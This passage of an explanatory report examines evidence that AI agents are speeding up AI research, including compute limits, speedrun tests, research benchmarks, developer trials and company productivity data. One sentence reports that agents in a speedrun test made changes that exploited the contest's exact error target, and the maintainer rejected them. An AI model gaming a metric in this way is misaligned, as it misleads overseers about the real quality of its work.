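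This argument is plausible, and the 700-fold improvement in training a model to match GPT-2 gives it some support, since people achieved it with a fixed target that is now modest. But GPT-2 had about 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, and many of the methods that helped came from companies working at much larger scales. Nobody has observed what a leading lab would discover if it knew it would never get more chips.

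### How long training runs need to be

Even with plenty of chips, a lab has to wait for a training run to finish. Epoch AI found, using data on 38 models, that training time for the largest language models has grown about 40% a year since 2020. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

Training runs probably can't keep getting longer, because a lab that trains for longer has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. Beyond a certain length, it would get a better model by waiting and doing a shorter run. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months and expects training runs to reach it around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029.

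A simple version of the calculation gives the same limit. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, their combined continuous growth rate is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 a year. The best length for a training run is the inverse of that rate, 1/1.4 years, or about 8.6 months.

By the same formula, the best length for a training run would fall to about one month if AI made software progress ten times as fast, because a model that took nine months to train would be badly out of date when it was finished. Long training runs are therefore partly a choice, and labs would probably shorten them if progress accelerated.

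Shorter training runs would reduce the generation time, but they use less computing. A one-month run on the same chips uses about an eighth as much as an 8.6-month run, so a lab would need three doublings in efficiency just to produce an equally good model. The formula also assumes that progress continues at the faster pace however long the runs are. If researchers learn important things only from large runs, shortening them would slow the progress that made shorter runs worthwhile.

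### Getting more from less computing

The most promising way around these limits is to predict large results from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest this can work for routine improvements. The modern components kept about the same advantage at every size they tested, so a lab could have judged them on small models. The Transformer's advantage grew with model size, but even this was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, because the researchers tested several sizes and compared the slopes. Their final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

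A test at a single size would have been misleading, because it would have shown perhaps an eightfold saving from a design whose saving eventually grew to a factor of hundreds. Some methods might even do worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones, and a lab that relied on small tests would discard them.

Testing models of several sizes doesn't always work either. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used a range of models to work out how to divide additional compute between a bigger model and more training data. They recommended putting most of it into the model. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later studies traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original models and partly to details such as which parameters the OpenAI researchers counted. At the scale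 of 2023, a developer who followed the 2020 advice would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one who followed the 2022 advice to get the same result.

Small tests can also mislead about models of the same size. When Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements separately, the gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the same improvements combined gave only a 7.9-fold gain. A lab therefore has to test improvements in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of improvements. Results also depend on careful tuning. Researchers long thought that SGD was much worse for training Transformers than Adam, the procedure that replaced it, but a later study found only a small difference with the right settings.

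Small experiments thus seem more reliable for modest refinements than for the rare changes that have mattered most. AI agents that run thousands of small tests could find the refinements much sooner, but in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the refinements since 2017 brought less than a tenfold gain in total. Chan and colleagues think further research could improve extrapolation from small tests, and AI may help with this. But the evidence so far does not show that useful tests are shrinking as fast as the frontier-experiment model requires for acceleration.

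Labs can also avoid long training runs by improving a model they already have. For Olmo 3, repeating only the post-training would take about a sixth as long as the whole process. The gains can be large, as the first reasoning models showed, although Gundlach and colleagues note that such models cost more to run. Compute still limits post-training, however. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far repeated improvements can go.

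A third option is to waste less compute. If better scheduling and fewer failed jobs raised a lab's chip use from 15 to 35 per cent of capacity, the lab could run 2.3 times as many experiments. AI agents are well suited to this kind of work, but the gain is limited because chips can't run above full capacity.

An experiment could measure how much these options help. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, and using AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. If doubling either labour or compute alone achieved little but doubling both achieved a lot, the two would be complements. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress in each case, but their answers would only be informed guesses. The most important tests would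 be expensive even with AI researchers because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, checking whether a method works at the largest scale takes enough compute for a training run of that size.

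## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

Historical records can't isolate what AI agents contribute to research. In a controlled test, testers give agents a research problem, a starting point and a fixed budget, then measure how much progress the agents make. The most informative test so far uses a problem from a public contest that people had already worked on for two years.

### A contest to train a small model faster

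In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and must reach a fixed level of error on a fixed set of web text. Entrants can change almost anything about the training method. They publish their code, so each new record builds on the last.

Between May 2024 and April 2026, entrants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. In an April note, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by the source of their ideas. Ideas taken directly from papers or existing software made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted ideas multiplied that speedup by 3, and ideas invented during the contest multiplied it by another 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. That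 idea was Muon, a procedure for updating a model's parameters that developers have since used to train models thousands of times larger.

### What each gain cost people

In July, METR (2026) estimated how much human work the records had taken. Two of the most prolific entrants said in interviews that six of their records, which together made training 9.8 per cent faster, took about 142 hours, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates by 58 per cent to match the interviews. This gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent from record 19 onwards, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Before record 19, each 1 per cent cost about $200, because entrants were mostly using ideas others had already developed.

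The cost of a gain rose about twelvefold as entrants moved from borrowing ideas to inventing them, then stayed flat while training speed doubled. A flat cost implies that β is about 0. If that held for AI research in general, any increase in research effort from better AI would accelerate progress.

METR doubts that the work required would stay constant over a wider range, and the evidence is weak even for this range. With β at 0.5, close to the estimate for Stockfish, the work required would have risen by only about 41 per cent, which might not show up in estimates this rough. For one record, the entrant reported 40 hours of work, while the language model's estimate was about seven. METR's total of 1,650 hours for the whole contest also excludes work by people who never set a record and time spent thinking about ideas in general, which one entrant put at about 500 hours over a year.

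The entrants thought the remaining ideas were getting harder to find, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. If they are right, β is above zero and the cost stayed flat because the researchers became more skilled.

### Six agents with $10,000 each

METR then gave six AI systems the code from record 78, which trains the model in about 86 seconds. Each system worked alone for up to five days, with 32 GPUs and a budget of $10,000 for experiments and its own running costs. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times.

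OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 made no progress, because their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5's gains levelled off at about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8's at about 1.5 per cent. Opus 4.8 tried dozens more settings after its last successful change without finding another improvement. The remaining two models, one of them GPT-5.2, also made real gains. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 of people's time would have produced a gain of about 4 per cent.

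METR summarises each result as an expenditure horizon, the budget below which an agent makes more progress than people and above which it makes less. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the cost of human work, which is uncertain. If people need $1,000 for each 1 per cent, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400.

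The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, which leaves useful gains of about 0.9 and 0.5 per cent. The maintainer described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but praised GPT-5.5 for finding and fixing a slow step in the program's data loading. Some of the rejected changes exploited the contest's exact error target, for example by freezing part of the network once the error was almost low enough.

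The agents might have done better in other conditions. Experiments took up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR expects that a more efficient set-up would lower the cost of the gains but probably not increase them. The starting point, record 78, already contained some improvements that AI had found. Starting from an earlier record would have avoided this, but when METR tried record 12, the models used later records they had seen in training.

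### Picking the apples within reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest why agents start fast and then stall. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An AI agent is like a robot that picks cheaply but reaches only the low branches, while a person can reach every apple. Cunningham and Shetty both work at METR, and the expenditure horizon is partly based on their idea.

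Let q be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x and y the spending on people and robots, and h and a how quickly each finds apples. The share of apples still on the tree is

q · e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − q) · e^(−hx)

Spending on robots reduces only the first term. Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements, and an agent can find 30 of them. For each $1,000 spent on the agent, it finds half of those 30 that still remain, and for each $1,000 spent on people, they find a tenth of all the remaining improvements.

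| Spending | Improvements found by people alone | Improvements found by the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 15 |
| $2,000 | 19 | 22.5 |
| $3,000 | 27 | 26 |
| $5,000 | 41 | 29 |
| $10,000 | 65 | 30 |

The agent finds more improvements than people do for the same money up to about $2,800, which is its expenditure horizon, but it never finds more than 30. A second copy that starts where the first one stopped finds almost nothing, so two agents do not match two people. The lab does best if it spends about $1,260 on the agent and the rest on people. People still find the same proportion of the remaining improvements per dollar, but they start with the improvements the agent has already found.

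Each generation of agents therefore brings a one-off gain, and the next gain requires agents that can find improvements the current ones can't. If companies release new agents often enough, these jumps could look like smooth progress. Progress could also sustain itself if each generation, without human help, improved the next by more than it had been improved by the previous one. This depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just beyond what current agents can find.

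If the model is right, an agent's gains should level off however much it spends. A fresh copy of the same agent should find little to improve in the finished code, but a better agent should find more. The model would be wrong if copies of one agent kept finding improvements at a steady cost. If better agents and people stalled at the same point, the explanation would be that the code was close to its limit, rather than that the agent had run out of improvements it was able to find.

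METR's results only partly fit this pattern. Newer AI models got further than older ones starting from the same code. But in the apple-picking model, the gain from doubling spending eventually shrinks to almost nothing, whereas the newer AI models gained roughly the same amount from each doubling, even as spending rose well into the thousands of dollars. Tests with larger budgets would help show whether their gains eventually shrink too.

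The model is also hard to quantify. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. An expenditure horizon of $3,300 is worth only 22 hours. They could attribute the difference to agents' earlier work on the code, since the model predicts smaller gains in that case, but the test did not measure the size of this effect.

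### What better agents found

The company Prime Intellect has run larger tests on another track of the contest, where entrants can change only the procedure that updates the parameters and a few related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, that carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The Opus agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

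However, the agents relied on methods that people were publishing at the time. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. So a human discovery can allow an agent to make more improvements. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this effect but leave it out of their simple model.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tested 18 models without internet access. All of them started from code that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed a claimed 2,600. The table shows four of the results.

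| Model | Steps needed after one day of work | Best result | Length of run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |

Better agents again made more progress from the same starting point. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, made half of its progress after the first day. But Prime Intellect extended only the most promising runs, so GPT-5.5's low score does not prove it had reached its limit. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

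None of the 18 models found a fundamentally new method, and most of them found similar ideas. The best ones got more out of these ideas by testing them more carefully, repeating experiments with borderline results and retrying rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed. How far an agent gets therefore seems to depend partly on whether it can distinguish a small gain from noise. Careful testing could bring large gains from known ideas, but Fable 5 was still catching up with progress people had already made.

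### From 3-fold to 52-fold on one task

Anthropic gives its new models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to *The Research Loop*, a blog post about Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3-fold (1.6 doublings) in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold (5.7 doublings) in April 2026.

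This is strong evidence that the models got much better at this task. But code that can run 52 times as fast must have been very inefficient to begin with, and gains are much smaller when people have already optimised the code. Cunningham and Shetty describe a test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agent tried about 700 changes to his training code over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. On record 78 of the speedrun, which many people had worked on, Opus 4.8 gained 1.5 per cent.

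By Amdahl's law, the effect on a company also depends on how much of its computing has that much room for improvement. If a tenth of it does, speeding up that tenth 52-fold instead of 3-fold increases overall speed by only about 4 per cent.

The task also has a clear target and a quick measure of success. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could become much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving at a broader range of useful work. Such narrow progress could still speed up AI research if most of it consisted of similar tasks. But researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking and what evidence would answer them.

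### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested this less measurable part of research. The study took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model built for tables is given unfamiliar data. An agent using Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for its running costs and additional money for GPUs. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

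Reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented GPU systems, with almost no human help. Nine of the 11 experts whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The agents failed because of poor research judgement. They started with ideas similar to those of the original authors, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for reasons that the human reviewers later gave, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

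If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their judgements to train better agents. This test can't show whether AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The agents had six days for questions that had taken people months, so the comparison was not quite fair. But they left more than half of their budget for running costs unspent, so more time alone might not have helped. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and two questions are a very small sample. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5. These models could do better, since careful testing distinguished them in Prime Intellect's experiment.

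How much agents can speed up AI progress depends partly on how much of that progress requires answering open-ended questions like these, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. If most progress comes from improving results on well-defined measures, agents could already contribute a great deal, but if it depends on occasional new ideas such as Muon, these tests suggest that people are still the limiting factor.

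### Trials with software developers

In all of these tests the agents worked mostly alone, but researchers usually work together with AI. The best-known randomised trial of people using AI tools ran from February to June 2025 and covered ordinary software development. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one (METR's summary, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that they took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster, which is a good reason to distrust self-reported gains from AI.

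The result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but more people refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) called the data unreliable and said the refusals probably made the speed-up look too small. This would happen if the people who refused were the ones AI helped most.

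*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the data to estimate an overall speed-up of 6 per cent. The estimate was 12 per cent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 per cent for the developer who seemed to benefit most. That last figure is probably too high, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate the true effect. None of these figures measures the effect of the agents available in late 2026, or the effect of any tool on AI research.

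### The missing experiment

A better experiment would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, as the last section proposed. For example, 40 teams could start from the same training code and work on it for six weeks. Teams would have either two or four researchers, some would have four times as many GPUs as others, and half would have AI agents. At the end, the organisers would test each team's best method on a larger model that none of the teams had used.

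Comparing teams of two and four with the same GPUs would show how much additional researchers help at a given moment. Comparing teams with and without agents would measure uplift directly, and comparing that uplift between teams with few and many GPUs would show whether a shortage of compute limits it. The organisers could also start some teams from an early version of the code and others from a much-improved one. If similar teams needed more work for each 1 per cent improvement on the later version, that would be evidence of a positive β, and it wouldn't depend on people's memories of how long they had worked.

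The experiment would need many teams because people's performance varies so much, as the 1968 debugging study found. Wages would come to about $4.3 million if teams averaged three people, each working 40 hours a week at $150 an hour. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but it would need some of its researchers to work without their usual tools, and METR's second trial suggests many would refuse.

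Using agents instead of people would avoid this problem. Researchers could restart the same agent from the same code repeatedly, whereas a person would remember the last attempt. A hundred runs at METR's budget would cost at most $1 million. The results would apply only to agents working alone, but researchers could test the apple-picking model directly by giving one agent's finished code to a fresh copy of that agent and then to a newer agent.

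Even a well-run experiment would measure the feedback from AI to research at only one moment. To find out whether that feedback was getting stronger, researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of agents, on problems the agents had not seen in training, and check whether the gains from one generation to the next were growing.

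## Records from AI companies and software firms

AI companies have not published an experiment of that kind, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released figures from their records of what their researchers and agents do each day. The figures show a large increase in code output and a much smaller one in the pace of model improvement. Anthropic's engineers produced about eight times as much code in mid-2026 as in 2024, while its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

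### Counting code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company thinks it is slightly too low, because the tracing misses some lines and people did not write all of the remaining ones by hand.

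The share of code written by AI depends heavily on which code is counted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had claimed that AI was writing 90 per cent of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined that claim and estimated that AI was writing about 50 per cent of merged code at the time, and probably closer to 90 per cent of all useful code, including scripts that people run once and discard.

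Even an exact figure for AI's share of code would be a poor measure of productivity. The share would be 80 per cent if agents took over four-fifths of the code that people used to type, leaving the team's total output unchanged. It would also be 80 per cent if people wrote as much as before and agents added four times that amount, in which case the team would produce five times as much code.

Code per engineer is a better measure. At Anthropic it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Anthropic's earlier page *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reported 67 per cent more pull requests per engineer per day as use of Claude Code spread. A pull request is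 a proposed set of code changes, which can be one line or thousands.

All this code also has to be checked, and Anthropic now has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a test on past changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website.

### What the agents do all day

At the start of 2026, OpenAI used at most 1 per cent of its research compute to run coding models. In its July announcement of GPT-5.6, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the company said that this share had grown 100-fold in six months, and a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. The figure does not show how large the share has become, and Cunningham and colleagues could find no data on what any lab spends on running agents for research.

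By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running AI agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. METR's speedrun test assumed that a person costs $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

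Running time is a better measure of what agents cost than of what they achieve. Anthropic published similar figures in an October study of its own workforce, which Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* summarises. At Anthropic, agents passed people in total working hours in March 2026, and by August the agents that employees personally directed were working six times as many hours as those employees. But agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve something, so an agent that worked twice as fast would shorten a session by only 10 per cent. The share of sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring.

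Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure how much of the company's research and development AI does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude did at least large parts of the task under close direction. It did none of the measured work autonomously, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, would require it to identify a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution without people.

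IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so Anthropic's own product was grading itself. The tasks also come from a month when agents were already widely used, so they probably include work that staff would not have thought worth doing a year earlier. And a jump from 1 to 26 per cent can come from gradual improvement, if many kinds of task were just below the "leads" level in February and just above it in August.

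### From tasks to research results

Agents are completing more of the tasks that researchers give them, but often with human help. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic says Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although a Claude model judged what counted as success. A less formal sign that agents save people time is that attendance fell at the office hours several OpenAI teams held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

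In one Anthropic project, agents worked on the whole research problem of getting a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one reliably. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They did much better than the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test, but Anthropic's staff had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

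Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose the next step in an investigation. It selected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. A Claude model that knew how the session had ended compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose poorly, the improvement between models is more informative than the 64 per cent. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 per cent of the time.

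More finished tasks should allow more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since records began in January 2025. The company's supply of chips had also grown a great deal, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone.

An episode in the same month suggests that chips still limit how many experiments OpenAI runs. On 7 August it restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of GPUs training models of that class by reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run, because the work they moved onto the freed chips offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

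### Ordinary software

Ordinary software firms are a useful comparison because the new versions they release to customers can be counted. He and colleagues (2026) report a doubling of pull requests, which measure activity rather than output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined both and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent.

Amdahl's law can account for the difference. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, output rises by 30 per cent when coding took up about 36 per cent of the original working time. That share is believable, since programmers also have to agree on what to build, test it and fix what breaks. Other explanations are possible. Each release might contain more than it used to, in which case 30 per cent understates the increase in output, or some of the additional code might be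 worth very little.

AI research also has to wait for experiments and training runs, which is a reason to expect an even smaller share of the additional code to turn into progress.

### How much faster people feel

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, to exclude new work that exists only because agents make it easy. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR's survey of technical workers found a smaller uplift, of 1.4 to 2 times.

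Anthropic expects that the true figure in March was somewhat below four. Respondents had to imagine working without tools they use all day, and one employee reported having written no code for about five months. METR's trial in early 2025 is another reason for doubt, because developers felt faster while working more slowly. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

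Even an accurate answer would cover only people's output, which is one part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third and σ is 1, a fourfold increase in people's output raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

### Trends in capability

If agents are speeding up research, AI models should eventually improve faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily since April 2024, by about 15 points a year, about 90 per cent faster than before. The faster growth began ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code, so coding agents did not cause it.

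METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic's summary, it rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. It has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. But just as agents were taking over most of the coding, METR had too few long tasks to measure the horizon of Mythos Preview precisely, and could say only that it was at least 16 hours.

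In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam asked *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Naam's question is fair, because if researchers were really getting four times as much done and that translated directly into better models, the steady line on Epoch AI's index would be hard to explain.

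One reply is that the effects take time to appear. Agents began working more total hours than people in March at Anthropic and in about June at OpenAI. Training and testing a large model takes months, so most of the research behind a model released in September would date from before agents did so much of the work. On this view, the first clear signs should appear in models that finished training in the second half of 2026, and outsiders mostly could not see those models.

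### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR looked at some of those models. It examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026, and published a report on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

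Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier finding that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration. METR's range for the whole acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times, and at the top of that range, the same 80 per cent share would mean AI sped up progress slightly more than twofold.

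This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up progress in finished models, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR said readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the cuts by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

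METR's own doubts are mostly about the comparison. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI may be improving unusually fast. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. These possibilities may help explain why Epoch AI's index shows no similar change. Epoch AI also tracks the best released model from any company, while METR could include unreleased Anthropic models.

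The figure of 1.9 may understate how much software progress sped up, because a model's score depends on both its training compute and the efficiency of its software. If software had been improving threefold a year and compute growing 4.5-fold, as in the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, software supplied about 42 per cent of the growth in the index. If compute then kept growing at the same rate while the index rose 1.9 times as fast, the contribution from software must have roughly tripled.

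Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. They weren't necessarily exaggerating, despite the gap between 12 and 1.9. With labour at a third of the weight, a true twelvefold uplift would raise research effort only about 2.3-fold, and most of the models METR assessed came from months when the tools were weaker.

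A pace that has nearly doubled would fit any of the three claims about faster research, from a one-off gain to self-sustaining acceleration, especially since training compute was still growing. Distinguishing between them requires estimating how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next.

### Whether one point leads to another

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of this. They ask what happens when AI gets one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with outside inputs fixed:

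1. The better AI raises research effort by some percentage, which nobody has measured directly.
2. The additional effort raises algorithmic efficiency. They set the return to research at 1, so 1 per cent more effort eventually makes software 1 per cent more efficient.
3. More efficient software produces more capable AI. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

A one-point gain leads to another full point only if it raises research effort by about 15 per cent, because each extra 1 per cent of effort adds 0.065 points. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

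The return of 1 is the ratio of two growth rates, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and the effort behind it both tripled each year. The 0.065 comes from comparing models' scores with their training compute, with each doubling of compute adding about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better software has the same effect as more compute, but Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale casts doubt on this.

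The first step uses Anthropic's poll. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift from AI. If uplift rose from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent. One point would then lead to about 0.56 of another, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration. The effect would still be strong, because this feedback, added up over all later rounds, would in the long run multiply growth from outside inputs by about 2.3.

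The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. Acceleration sustains itself when the last column is above 1.

| Assumption | Research effort added per point | Return to research | Points gained from one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 9% | 1 | 0.56 |
| The true uplift is twofold | 4% | 1 | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift, but labour has a third of the weight | 3% | 1 | 0.19 |
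| Efficiency improves sevenfold a year | 9% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Efficiency improves tenfold a year | 9% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| All of the uplift came in the last 8 points | 19% | 1 | 1.1 |

The conclusion reverses at a return to research of about 1.8. The comparable estimate from Ho and Whitfill is 0.95, for OpenAI. Their estimate of 1.9 for language models is just above the threshold, but it does not belong in this calculation because it is based on a count of papers, while Cunningham and colleagues count staff and computing together.

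The return could still be higher, because some estimates of efficiency growth are well above threefold a year. But effort may also have grown faster. If agents made up 5 per cent of research spending and their use grew 100-fold in a year, total effort would have grown about 3.6-fold instead of threefold. If efficiency still tripled, the return would fall to about 0.86.

The uplift figure probably makes the feedback look too strong. Cunningham and colleagues say that fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They also say that research output rises by less than people's own output because labour is only one input. The poll was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. In a METR note, two members of the group describe the whole calculation as "very loose" and a first draft.

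But the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to doing most of the coding. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point's effect to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If all the uplift came in the second half of the 16 points, the recent value would be above the threshold. The rapid growth in agents' share of research compute also suggests that the effect is rising, as does METR's finding that AI's contribution to Anthropic's acceleration grew over time.

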